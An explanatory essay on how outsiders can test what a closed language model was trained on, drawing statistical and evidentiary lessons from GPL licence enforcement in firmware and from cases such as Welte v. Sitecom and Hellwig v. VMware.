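# Verifying what a closed model was trained on, with lessons from software licence enforcement

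## What has to be shown, and how sure one must be

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of existing text, called the training data. Many commercial developers publish neither the training data nor the model. They keep the model on their own computers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send text and receive an answer. A closed model is one that outsiders can reach only in this way.

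Outsiders have several reasons to ask what a closed model was trained on. A scholarly publisher may suspect a developer of using its journals, and an AI company may suspect a competitor of using its dataset; *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) gives both examples. The creator of a benchmark, a set of questions for measuring models, may worry that the questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may only reflect recall. The questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark, are all over the web, but *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that this does not prove that any model memorised them.

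Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, use the term "training data proof" for evidence that would convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on particular data. Outside tests of the model matter when nobody admits anything, but such proof is not always needed. As Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright case about training on books, relied on company documents and admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

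Enforcers of software licences faced a similar difficulty when a manufacturer shipped only a binary, a program in machine-readable form without its source code. They could at least take the binary apart, whereas someone testing a closed model has only its answers.

### What an API reveals

According to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), users of a closed model can see their prompts, the tokens (words or word fragments) it returns and, in some cases, log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities it gave those tokens. They cannot see its architecture or its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Even inspecting the weights would not settle what the model was trained on, since they contain no links back to the training texts.

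Log-probabilities are very useful to a tester, but APIs differ in which ones they return. The most useful APIs give a probability for every token in a text the tester submits, such as a journal article. Niu and colleagues' method needs this. Other APIs give probabilities only for what the model itself writes. When *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026) examined GPT-4, GPT-4's API gave the twenty most likely tokens at each step, which may not include the article's actual next word. Many commercial models give no probabilities at all, according to *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), so the tester has only plain text.

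That text is also not always the model's raw output. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude wrap the model in software that can alter the prompt or filter the answer. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a product may therefore never return a passage its model has memorised. So failing to extract a passage is weak evidence that the developer did not train on it.

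### How training leaves a trace

In rough outline, the developer starts training with weights that predict badly and gives the program a stretch of text. For each position in the text, the program assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The dog barked at the", in Lemley and Cooper's example, a trained model may give "cat" a higher probability than "moon". A training procedure compares the program's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this step across all the training data.

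The quantity that the procedure pushes down is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of L tokens it is the average

loss = −(1/L) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + … + log p(token L, given all before it)]

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; at one in ten it is 2.30. Loss tends to be lower on text from the training data, and most of the tests that outsiders have proposed depend on this. But loss is also low on text that is easy to predict. A boilerplate legal notice has a low loss whether or not the developer trained on that particular notice. A tester can therefore infer little from a raw loss without knowing what it would have been had the model not been trained on the text.

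Training on any one text usually changes a model only slightly, because the text accounts for a few small adjustments among a vast number. Ertan and colleagues note that developers typically run each text through the model about once in the main phase of training. Repetition increases the effect more than proportionally. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models seldom memorise passages with few duplicates in the data. Rare wording also makes memorisation more likely. In an experiment in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a small model trained on English text could reproduce an entire stray Japanese sequence from its first token.

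Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how faint a trace a training text ordinarily leaves in a model. They trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters to compare each text's loss in models trained with and without it. They scored their test by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With one pass over a dataset of normal size for the model, the AUC never reached 0.7. When they gave a model half the data twice instead of all of it once, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. These models are small by commercial standards, and memorisation tends to grow with size, so the figures may not carry over exactly. But Hayes and colleagues could also train as many comparison models as they liked,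 which no outsider can do for a commercial model.

A passage that thousands of websites quote is thus a fairly promising target. An ordinary journal article that appears once is a poor one.

### Four different claims

"They trained on my work" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for another.

A claim that a model was trained on a work can mean that the developer used one exact copy, such as the file behind a publisher's paywall. This matters when the complaint is about how the developer got the file. The model's behaviour can hardly ever show which copy the developer used unless that copy contains something unique, because identical copies leave identical traces.

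A looser claim is that the developer used the text, from whatever source. Evidence for this can mislead when the work is famous, because a model can also learn about the work from what other people have written. Zhang and colleagues imagine a developer who removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the training data but keeps the encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages. The resulting model would still predict the published book better than a version with a hero called Leo Osborne. They make the same point about authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence, since a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages. The claimant also has to decide whether a paraphrase counts. Ertan and colleagues think it should, because copyright covers more than exact duplication.

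The claim can also concern a collection, such as a newspaper's archive. A tester can then combine weak signals from many items, but a positive result does not show which items the developer used. The result may also come from a similar dataset. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* that training on one can produce the same behaviour as training on the dataset in question, which is a real worry when several companies sell overlapping scrapes of the same websites.

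Finally, a company may claim that a rival built its model from the company's own, either by adjusting a copy of the weights or by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate question from the use of a dataset, but it can complicate the other three. Hohensinner and colleagues note that proprietary data in the first model can pass to the second, so a developer might release a model with traces of a book the developer never had.

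Retrieval can imitate any of these. A system with a search tool can quote an article perfectly even if the article played no part in training, and it can find and repeat another model's published answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) switched search off to separate what models had learned in training from what they looked up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% on one benchmark without search and 49.4 points higher with it, so the score with search would greatly overstate what it had learned in training. A tester must therefore at least switch off the search tool, and must also keep the text out of the prompt. Repeating a sentence on request is no evidence of what a chatbot was trained on, as Cooper (2026) observes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper wrote that note after would-be plaintiffs asked about a paper whose measurements, in Cooper's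 view, risked this mistake.

### Errors and p-values

Tests of these claims start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the developer did not train the model on the data. Zhang and colleagues make this precise with a thought experiment. The developer has collected the text with the rest of its data and flips a coin to decide whether to delete the text before training. The null hypothesis is that it deleted the text. Even then, the remaining data may contain reviews of the text or quotations from it, so a claimant has to decide which of the four claims to make before choosing a test.

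The false positive rate is how often the test comes out positive when the developer did not use the text, and the true positive rate is how often it comes out positive when the developer did. A test with a true positive rate of 30% misses 70 of every 100 works that were in the data, so a negative result does not show that the developer left a work out. Strictly, the false positive rate refers to many hypothetical training runs without the text, and an outsider cannot carry out even one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can put an upper limit on this rate for ordinary, unmarked data, but that a claimant who planted a random string before publication can calculate it.

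A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American judges, illustrates this with the conspiracy trial of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock. The clerk's panel of 350 potential jurors included 102 women, while a random draw from a half-female population would include about 175 on average. The p-value is about 4 in a quadrillion, so chance is not a plausible explanation for that panel. With 155 women, the p-value would have been about 4%.

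A tiny p-value rules out chance but not other explanations. Kaye and Stern cite a casino that proved its craps tables were earning far too little (6% against an expected 20%) and blamed particular employees. The court accepted that something was wrong but not that those employees were responsible, because other kinds of cheating would have produced the same shortfall. For a closed model, the other explanations include retrieval, quotations on third-party sites and a similar dataset.

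### More likely than not

In an ordinary civil case in the United States, the claimant has to show that the alleged fact is more likely true than not. Lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence and often put it at just over 50%. A p-value does not measure the probability that a claim is true, though litigants sometimes treat it as if it did. In *Giles v. Wyeth*, a 2007 case that Kaye and Stern list among examples of this mistake, the plaintiff argued that a p-value of 0.15 amounted to 85% certainty and so easily met the standard. The Drug and Device Law Blog, which takes the defendants' side, criticises plaintiffs who make a similar mistake by claiming that an expert who insists on a p-value of 0.05 is demanding 95% certainty when the law requires only 51%.

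Both arguments turn a probability around. Pandya (2025), in *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence*, a handout for law students, keeps the two directions apart: how probable the evidence is if the fact is true, and how probable the fact is given the evidence. A p-value is a statement about evidence, calculated on the assumption that the claimant is wrong. The civil standard is a statement about the fact. (Whether a judge will admit the evidence at all is a separate matter, with its own rules.)

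Turning a test result into a probability that the developer used the data requires an estimate of how likely that was before the test. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a way of marking data that, in one setting, detected 73.4% of the models trained on marked text at a false positive rate of 1%. A positive result is then about 73 times likelier if the developer used the data than if it did not, so it multiplies the odds of use by about 73. If the initial probability was one in ten, it rises to 89%, but if it was one in a thousand, it rises to only about 7%, which is too low to win a civil case.

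### Testing many works

Suppose a publisher tests 1,000 works, of which the developer used 100, and the test has a true positive rate of 30%. It correctly flags 30 works. The number it wrongly flags depends on its false positive rate on the other 900. The last column repeats the calculation for a developer who used only 10 of the 1,000.

| False positive rate | Wrong accusations | All accusations | Share correct | Share correct if only 10 were used |
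|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 75 | 40% | 6% |
| 1% | 9 | 39 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | about 31 | 97% | 75% |

In the main example, a flagged work is more likely to be unused than used if the false-positive rate is 5%, the conventional threshold in much of social science. The two are equally likely at a rate of about 3.3%, where the 900 unused works produce as many flags as the 100 used ones.

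The table also overstates how well strict tests perform, because it keeps the true positive rate at 30% while the false positive rate falls, and real tests lose power as they get stricter. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a true positive rate of 19.8% at a 1% false positive rate on one dataset, and 2.6% at 0.1% on another. At that last rate, the publisher in the example would get two or three correct accusations and about one wrong one, and would miss 97 works. Those results also come from models that had just been given extra training on the texts in question. Results were worse for the main phase of training, where *CheckMIABench* (2026) found that no method it tried on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters had an AUC significantly above chance. If a test does no better than chance, the share of correct accusations in the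 example is 10% at every threshold.

The same arithmetic applies to testing one work against many models. If no developer used a particular novel, a test with a 5% false positive rate run on 20 unrelated models still has a 64% chance of producing at least one positive. Trying twenty prompts, or twenty versions of the test, has a similar effect. Kaye and Stern give the example of a coin, where ten heads in the first ten tosses is strong evidence of bias, but a run of ten somewhere in a few thousand tosses is to be expected. They advise experts to disclose every comparison they made. A claimant who reports the one model that tested positive and omits the other nineteen risks being asked about them in cross-examination.

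One remedy is a stricter threshold. The simplest version divides the 5% by the number of works, so each of 1,000 works would need a p-value below 0.00005, and few would pass. Niu and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong accusations in the final list. The tester ranks the works from lowest to highest p-value and accepts the longest list whose last p-value is at most q × k/m, where q is the tolerable share of errors, k is the length of the list and m is the number of works tested. To accuse 30 works out of 1,000 with q at 10%, the thirtieth p-value must be 0.003 or less. The guaranteed limit on wrong accusations depends on having comparison documents of the same kind that the developer certainly did not use, and these are hard to find for published books.

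The guarantee also applies to the list as a whole. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) argues for judging sets this way because rigorous proof about single items is not possible. A publisher suing over a whole catalogue may be able to accept about three wrong titles in thirty. An author with one book on that list cannot tell whether hers is one of the three, and will need a much lower error rate for that book or some other kind of evidence.

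## How licence violations are found in shipped software

People who enforce software licences rarely need statistical tests, because they can take the product apart and look for the code. The licence most often at issue is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use and sell a program but requires whoever distributes it in compiled form to offer its source code on the same terms. The GPL covers Linux, the operating system kernel inside many routers and televisions, and BusyBox, a bundle of small utilities that often ships with Linux.

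Many violations are accidental. *Finding Software License Violations Through Binary Code Clone Detection* (Hemel, Kalleberg and colleagues, 2011) reports that the company selling a device often does little more than brand it. Linksys, for example, bought its WRT54G router from CyberTAN, which had built it around a Broadcom chipset. Each company in such a chain may pass on binaries without the matching source code, and the last one may not know what software the product contains. This helps investigators, because a company that does not know it is copying will not try to hide it.

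### From the shop to the source code

The investigator starts by buying the product. Under version 2 of the GPL, a seller can either supply the source code with the device or include a written offer, valid for three years, to supply it to anyone who asks. *FOSS compliance engineering in the embedded industry* (Coughlan and Hemel, 2009) explains that the offer may be in the manual, on the box, on a separate leaflet or in the device's menus.

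The gpl-violations.org project, which enforces the copyright of Harald Welte and other Linux developers, received many false alarms from the public. People often reported a company for putting firmware (the software that runs a device) on its website without the source code beside it. They overlooked that the GPL allows this if the company has made a written offer to supply the source code.

The investigator then needs a copy of the firmware. The easiest source is an update file from the manufacturer's website, but an update may replace only part of the device's software. It often leaves out the bootloader, the small program that starts everything else. Many bootloaders are under the GPL, and manufacturers often forget to release their source code, so a careful investigator also copies the contents of the device's memory chip.

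A firmware file usually contains a kernel and one or more file systems (organised collections of files), packed end to end and compressed. The investigator has to find where each part begins. Manufacturers often fill the gaps with zeros so that the next part starts at a fixed position, so a long run of zeros can help locate the next part. Most compressed files and file systems also begin with characteristic bytes that the investigator can search for.

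Coughlan and Hemel demonstrate this on version 8.09.1 of OpenWrt, a free replacement firmware for routers. They first ran `strings`, a standard tool that prints every run of readable characters in a file, and got what looked like gibberish. But a listing of the raw bytes showed the values 1f 8b 08, which mark the start of gzip-compressed data, 28 bytes into the file. They cut out everything from that point and decompressed it, which gave them a small program that only loads and decompresses the kernel. The kernel began 2,316 bytes into the firmware file and was compressed in another format, LZMA, which is easy to miss because it does not always start with the same bytes. After they decompressed the kernel, `strings` printed text that plainly came from Linux.

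Further on, a run of zeros ended at byte 775,168 with the letters "hsqs", the start of a compressed file system called SquashFS. The usual unpacking tool failed with a decompression error. They guessed that this part used LZMA too, and that a version of the tool built from OpenWrt's own source code would open it. (The listing contains a shortcut. Just before the gzip data are three numbers, stored lowest byte first, which work out at 28, 2,316 and 775,168.)

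Unpacking often takes only a few minutes. The investigator then runs `strings` on the unpacked programs to extract their readable text, and searches for that text in known source code. This works because a compiler translates a programmer's instructions into machine code but copies messages meant for users, such as error messages, copyright notices and version numbers, unchanged. For example, "BusyBox v" followed by a number is a good sign that a program contains BusyBox.

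Finding the program does not show whether the manufacturer has met its obligations. If the manufacturer has released source code, the investigator still has to check that it is complete and belongs to this product, which takes far longer than unpacking. The best check is to compile the code and compare the result with the shipped binary.

*Practical GPL Compliance* (Hemel and Coughlan, 2017) begins by comparing the checksums of the shipped binary and one rebuilt from source. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and if the two match, the files are identical. They seldom match, because Linux and BusyBox record the time of compilation inside the binary and other programs record folder names. The investigator then compares the file sizes, after removing any debugging information, and the lists of strings in the two binaries. If only dates and folder names differ, the binaries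 are almost certainly the same. Other differences are harder to interpret, because a different compiler or different settings can change the machine code a great deal even when the source is right. The investigator therefore needs an exact description of how the manufacturer built the original.

### When the firmware will not open

Some manufacturers encrypt their firmware, and the device decrypts it at startup with a key stored inside, so an investigator without the key cannot read the update file. Hemel and colleagues found this encryption to be very common in televisions that run Linux. Other manufacturers use a much weaker method, which combines the data with a short repeating key using XOR. XOR with zero leaves the key unchanged, so the key appears repeatedly in the encrypted file wherever the original firmware had a run of zeros.

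A second obstacle is a slightly altered file system. For example, according to Coughlan and Hemel, devices with certain Broadcom and Texas Instruments chips use modified versions of SquashFS that standard tools cannot read. An investigator can sometimes adapt the tools.

If not, the device still has to read its own software, so the investigator can try to get in while it is running. Most such devices have a serial port for maintenance, though it may be only a row of solder points on the circuit board. Soldering pins to it often gives access to the bootloader and then to a command line. Manufacturers also leave remote-login services switched on surprisingly often, and a bug in the device's web page may let the investigator download the decrypted files. Some of these methods may be illegal in some countries, and Coughlan and Hemel advise asking a lawyer first.

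Hemel and colleagues used another method for a program on an ordinary computer. Spotify had disguised the code of its music player, so the researchers ran the player and copied its contents from the computer's memory. The copy may also include libraries that belong to the user's computer and that Spotify never distributed, so someone has to check each match by hand before accusing anyone.

Investigators can also examine a device without opening it. Operating systems respond slightly differently to unusual network messages, and a scanner such as nmap uses these differences to guess which one a device is running. Coughlan and Hemel use such a fingerprint to guide their search but say it is not enough to use as evidence. It shows how the device behaves, which is at best an indirect sign of whose code is inside. An outsider testing a closed model usually has only this kind of indirect evidence,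 unless the API leaks something explicit, such as an internal model name.

### Automated matching

An engineer searching by hand finds only the programs she thinks of looking for. The Binary Analysis Tool, which Hemel and colleagues presented in 2011, instead compares a binary with a large library of free software. They extracted 42 million strings from 1.7 million source files belonging to Fedora, a collection of Linux software. The tool looks up each string it finds in a binary and adds to the score of every package, or program, that contains it:

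contribution = length of the string / 5^(n − 1)

where n is the number of packages containing the string. A 30-character message found in one package is worth 30 points. If two packages contain it, each gets 6, and if three do, each gets 1.2. "Out of memory" appears in 586 packages and is worth practically nothing. The tool reports packages that score more than 100.

Researchers usually describe such tools by their precision, the share of reported matches that are correct, and their recall, or true positive rate. Hemel and colleagues measured both on ten programs they had built themselves, so they knew the contents, and got averages of 85% and 83%. Precision was much lower on real products. The tool was right about 42 of the 88 packages it reported in the firmware of a Vodafone device, 26 of 38 in an Asus router and 27 of 88 in the copy of Spotify's memory. They could not calculate recall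 for these products because nobody outside the companies had a full list of the contents.

The false positive rate was nevertheless low. The library has at least 3,495 packages, since that many contain the string "%s", so the 46 errors on the Vodafone firmware are at most about 1.4% of the packages that were not in it. As with the publisher testing a thousand works, even a low rate produces many errors when there are so many candidates. Ranking the packages by score helps a good deal, since the 18 highest-scoring packages for the Vodafone firmware were all correct.

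Searching for a library's strings can fail when an app contains too few of them. In *Identifying Open-Source License Violation and 1-day Security Risk at Large Scale*, Duan, Bijlani and colleagues (2017) found that the Binary Analysis Tool missed all 41 uses of a common JPEG library in their test for this reason. Their own tool, OSSPolice, also compares the names of functions that a library makes available to other programs. It scores each folder of the source code separately, so an app that uses a small part of a large project can still match that part. On 295 uses of libraries in Android apps whose source code is public, OSSPolice had a precision of 82% and a recall of 87%, against 75% and 61% for the Binary Analysis Tool. The figures for OSSPolice are probably slightly too high, because Duan and colleagues adjusted its thresholds on the same apps.

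Duan and colleagues then raised the tool's thresholds and ran it on 1.6 million free apps from Google's store, where it flagged more than 40,000 as possible violations of the GPL or a related licence. A match does not prove a violation, because the developer may have permission to use the code under another licence. For example, 34,055 of the matches were to MuPDF, a document viewer whose owner also sells commercial licences, and which Adobe's licensees may use too. When the researchers sent the company a list of apps, it removed its own customers and returned the rest.

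Function names can also disappear. In LibPNG, an image library, more than 95% of the strings are printed messages, most of which a developer can remove with a compiler setting. *LibDB* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares the machine code itself. A neural network converts each function into a list of numbers, so that functions compiled from the same source get similar lists. LibDB then checks whether the matching functions also call one another in the same pattern. In a test on 24 Android apps, this check raised precision from 15.3% to 55.3% without lowering recall.

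However, machine code is a less stable feature than text. Tang and colleagues searched for a function among 18.6 million others and counted how often the right one was among the hundred closest matches. It was there 80% of the time if the two copies differed only in compiler version, but less than 5% of the time if one was compiled without optimisation (the compiler's rewriting of code to make it faster) and the other at the highest level. When they removed every string and function name from the apps, 96.5% of LibDB's reports were correct, but it found only 32.2% of the libraries.

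All three tools can find only what is already in their databases. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RelicBOM*, measured how much this matters using 1,173 files from Debian, another collection of Linux software. All the files came from projects missing from the existing tools' databases. None of the four tools they tried identified more than 0.3% of the projects. RelicBOM has a language model read the strings and propose names, then accepts a name only if fixed checks find support for it in the file. It identified 39.6% of the projects. It could hardly have found them all, since 198 of the files do not contain the project's name.

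| Tool | What it compares | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Analysis Tool (Hemel and colleagues) | Strings | 10 programs with known contents | 85% | 83% |
| OSSPolice (Duan and colleagues) | Strings and function names | 295 library uses in Android apps | 82% | 87% |
| LibDB (Tang and colleagues) | Strings, function names, machine code and calls | 172 library uses in 24 Android apps | 55% | 94% |
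| RelicBOM (Yu and colleagues) | Strings, interpreted by a language model and then checked | 1,173 files from projects missing from other tools' databases | 79% | 40% |

The tests differ too much for the table to rank the tools. It may also overstate how well the older tools work, because researchers tend to test on libraries that their database covers. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study of eleven tools on 1,873 libraries, which found an average recall below 60%. Libraries missing from the database matter less to someone enforcing a licence than to someone listing everything in a device, because an enforcer knows whose code she is looking for and can add it.

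### Why innocent programs match

The Binary Analysis Tool's formula mostly deals with false matches caused by ordinary wording, but other false matches involve strings that look distinctive. In a test on the program Subversion, the tool wrongly reported Wireshark, a network analyser, partly because Wireshark's source contains the text "originatorSignatureValue". That is also the name of a variable in OpenSSL, an encryption library that Subversion does use. Wireshark and OpenSSL both contain this unusual name because it comes from a technical subject they both deal with.

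Programmers often copy a whole library into their own project, which can cause false matches. In the Fedora collection, 27 packages contain a copy of the database program SQLite, so a binary that includes SQLite will share long, unusual strings with all of them. Similarly, MuPDF contains a copy of FreeType, a library for drawing text, which has a far more permissive licence than MuPDF. In Duan and colleagues' test, the Binary Analysis Tool found 13 uses of FreeType but also reported five uses of MuPDF that were not there. Because of such an error, a company that had done nothing wrong could receive a letter demanding its source code.

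Two programs that include code from the same library can look as if one had copied the other, which *DERED* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls "deceptive reuse". The file-compression programs minizip and lzbench, for example, resemble each other because both include code from the bzip2 library, although neither took anything from the other. DERED tries to work out the direction of copying from how functions call one another, because shared code tends to have a different place in the network of calls in the library that supplies it than in a program that borrows it. It detected libraries with an F1 score of 97.7%. F1 is an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low.

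An expert preparing for a lawsuit can also remove code that many programs share. The expert must do this before counting similarities, or two unrelated Windows programs will seem to have a lot in common. Software Litigation Consulting keeps a database of fingerprints of standard functions, compiler start-up code and Microsoft's sample code, and the firm's comparison program ignores any function in the database. For a language model, the equivalent of this shared code is a passage that the claimant's website and many others have all quoted from somebody else.

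### Copied mistakes

Two programmers solving the same problem or following the same standard can independently write the same correct code. They are much less likely to make the same odd mistake, so a shared error is often better evidence of copying than shared correct code.

The best-known example is the dispute between Cadence and Avant!, two makers of software for designing computer chips. In 1995 a Cadence engineer recognised a bug in Avant!'s program as one he had accidentally put into Cadence's program years earlier. The bug prompted an investigation that included a search of Avant!'s offices and a comparison of the two companies' source code.

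A shared mistake can have an innocent explanation. Both companies may have used a library that contained it, or a competitor may have reproduced it on purpose so that customers' old files would keep working. The claimant has to show that the mistake came from her own code, which is easy if she remembers making it. Several unrelated mistakes are much harder to explain away than one, particularly if they don't affect what the program does, such as misspellings in messages that users never see.

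### What makes a binary good evidence

If a manufacturer releases new firmware the day after receiving a complaint, the investigator still has the old version, and its checksum lets anyone confirm that they are looking at the same file. But the developer of a closed model can alter or withdraw it at any time, and the model may answer the same question differently on each attempt.

Because the file is fixed, the other side's expert can run `strings` on the same bytes, get the same list and argue about what it means. This is a reason to prefer strings to more abstract measures. Hemel and colleagues also tried compressing a binary together with a known library and measuring how much space this saves. On their ten programs, this method was right slightly more often than string matching (91% against 85%), though they compared the programs with only 134 library files. But it produces a single number,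 and the user cannot see which parts of the two files led to it. With string matching, an expert can show a judge the list of matching messages next to the source code that contains them.

An investigator can also check how likely a match is to be a coincidence. If a manufacturer says that anyone might have written a particular error message, she can search thousands of unrelated programs for it. In the Subversion test, 2,901 of the matching strings appeared in no other package in the collection, which is too many to be a coincidence. The search does not cover other companies' private code, and it cannot rule out a common source that is missing from the collection. But it gives her a real comparison group of programs written without the claimant's code, which outsiders testing a commercial model lack.

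## How software licence cases were proved, settled and lost

Anyone who buys a device can inspect its software, so in the best-known GPL cases the manufacturers hardly disputed that their devices contained Linux or BusyBox. They argued about who had written the code, who had the right to sue and whether the source code they had handed over was complete.

### Harald Welte's cases in Germany

Welte, the Linux developer behind gpl-violations.org, led the team that wrote netfilter/iptables, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. In 2004 Sitecom, a maker of network equipment, offered firmware for one of its routers on its website without mentioning the GPL or supplying the source code. The District Court of Munich I's *Judgment* (2004) records that this firmware contained netfilter/iptables in compiled form, including two modules Welte had written alone. He sent a warning letter on 18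 March and applied for an injunction on 1 April, and the court granted it the next day. The injunction barred Sitecom from distributing the software unless it named the licence, included its text and made the source code available.

Those two modules probably saved Welte a lot of trouble, because Sitecom might otherwise have asked which of the roughly 55,000 lines in netfilter/iptables, written by several programmers, were his. The court found that he was at least a co-author, which was enough for his claim.

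Sitecom's German subsidiary argued that Welte had sued the wrong company, because it only provided support and its Dutch parent distributed the firmware. The judgment does not record any denial that the code was there. The court rejected the subsidiary's argument because the German version of the website gave only the subsidiary's name and address. Attacking the GPL would not have helped, because Sitecom had no permission to use the code without a valid licence and had lost its permission under a valid one by breaking the terms. The parties later settled, according to WilmerHale's *Second Injunction Enforcing GPL Issued in Germany*, and by June 2005 Sitecom had put the terms of the GPL on the router's web page.

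D-Link, another manufacturer, had already broken the licence before the violation that Welte took to court. *GPL passes acid test in German court*, an article on Linux.com, reports that after the first violation D-Link signed a promise to stop and paid Welte's costs for lawyers, a test purchase and reverse engineering. Welte then found Linux in a D-Link network storage device, the DSM-G600, that came without the licence text, the source code or an offer to supply the code. This time D-Link signed a declaration but refused to pay, and wrote that it did not think the GPL was binding.

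The District Court of Frankfurt ruled for Welte against D-Link in September 2006. According to *Another GPL win in Germany* (2006), the court confirmed his rights in the code, the violation and the validity of the GPL under German law. It also ordered D-Link to pay for his lawyers, the test purchase and the work of taking the device apart. These costs came to 2,871.44 euros, according to an English translation of the judgment in *German-GPL victorious in Frankfurt district court* (2006), and D-Link had to pay part of that sum only in return for the device.

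### The BusyBox suits in the United States

In September 2007 the Software Freedom Law Center, acting for BusyBox developers, filed the first American lawsuit to enforce the GPL against Monsoon Multimedia, whose Hava device let people watch their home television remotely. According to FOSS Force, the case ended about a month later, when Monsoon agreed to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer, tell its customers about their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. Suits against Xterasys and Verizon later that year were also settled with payments and promises to comply.

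In 2009 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, sued Best Buy and thirteen other companies over BusyBox. Most settled. One, the television maker Westinghouse Digital, stopped defending itself, and in 2010 the judge ruled against it by default.

These cases showed that American companies would pay rather than fight over BusyBox, but we can learn very little from them about how good the technical evidence was. A company that settles within a month never questions the other side's expert in court, and a default judgment is even less informative because nobody argues for the defendant.

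### Hellwig v. VMware

Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued VMware in Hamburg over ESXi, a product that lets one computer run several operating systems at once. The Software Freedom Conservancy paid for the case. ESXi has a proprietary core called vmkernel and a second part, vmklinux, which VMware built from modified Linux code. Edge (2016), in *GPL compliance suit against VMware dismissed*, writes that vmklinux unquestionably contained Hellwig's code and copyright notices. VMware complied with the GPL for vmklinux, but Hellwig claimed that the two parts formed a single work, so VMware had to license vmkernel under the GPL as well.

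According to IPKat's *VMware GPL case is back in court* (2019), VMware argued that Hellwig had no standing to sue, and that the Linux-derived part of its software was a separate work that communicated with the rest through a stable interface. Nearly everyone who followed the case was interested in the second argument, but the courts never ruled on it.

Welte attended the hearing in February 2016 and described it in *Report from the VMware GPL court hearing* (2016). The judges said they were not technical experts. At first they thought the dispute was about copies of Linux running on top of ESXi, and both sides had to explain that it was about Linux code inside ESXi. Few facts were in dispute, but VMware said it could attribute very few functions to Hellwig, perhaps 1% of the Linux code in the product, and the judges found this claim hard to assess. Programmers had edited, moved and restructured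 the same lines for years, and under German law an author's rights can fade if later editing makes the original contribution barely recognisable. The court said it might appoint an expert.

It did not appoint one, and later that year it dismissed the case. Before the court would consider how vmkernel and vmklinux were connected, Hellwig had to pass three tests:

1. He had to say exactly which parts of Linux he had modified, and how.
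2. He had to show that those modifications were substantial enough for copyright.
3. He had to show that VMware had used them.

He had submitted a good deal of evidence, all of which a Linux developer would have understood at once. Edge's account of the ruling explains what was wrong with each part of it:

| What Hellwig submitted | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|
| The public archive of every change to Linux | Far too broad, with no indication of which changes he relied on |
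| A CD with the entire Linux source code | The court and VMware did not have to search it for his work |
| Lists naming the last person to edit each line | They did not show where those lines appeared in vmklinux |
| Examples from a full comparison of Linux and vmklinux | Only samples, not the comparison |
| Two files in VMware's product with his copyright notice | They named him as a possible author but did not prove what he had written |
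| Code for SCSI, a system for connecting disks | VMware attributed only eight functions to him and said that one of them was switched off |
| 19 changes to another part of the SCSI code | No link to vmklinux, and no explanation of why the work went beyond ordinary programming |

VMware also argued that in the other seven SCSI functions, other people had written more than half the lines or Hellwig had only modified or moved them. The court said he should have stated his share more exactly. The judges had already raised their doubts at the hearing and given him extra time to answer them.

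Hellwig's case lacked a list showing, for each line, that he had written it, that it took real creative work, and where it appeared in VMware's file. Edge thinks Hellwig's lawyers did not expect the court to want so much detail. After the dismissal, the Conservancy published a comparison by its own Bradley Kühn that found considerable similarity between Hellwig's contributions and vmklinux. In Edge's view, even this was a technical analysis and not the line-by-line annotation the court seemed to want.

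The appeal failed in February 2019 on the same grounds, according to *Hellwig and VMware go in peace (for now)* (Giedrimaite, 2019). The first court had also ordered Hellwig to pay VMware's costs. He still got much of what he had asked for, because VMware announced that it would remove the Linux-derived part from the product. Hellwig said this would finally bring the company into compliance.

The difference from Welte's first case is mostly in the choice of code. Both men were prominent Linux developers suing in German courts over code that was plainly in the product. Welte could point to two modules that nobody else had worked on, while Hellwig relied on scattered edits to files with many authors. (Welte's dispute was also simpler. In Peterson's *GPL enforcement action in Hellwig v. VMware dismissed, with an appeal expected*, a lawyer at Red Hat notes that earlier cases mostly involved a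 plain failure to supply source code.)

A newspaper that accuses a model developer could easily end up in Hellwig's position. Its archive includes agency reports, syndicated columns and quotations from press releases. Even excellent evidence that the developer trained on the archive would not show which articles were the newspaper's own. A claimant does better to start with texts it can prove it wrote alone, even if there are far fewer of them.

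### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

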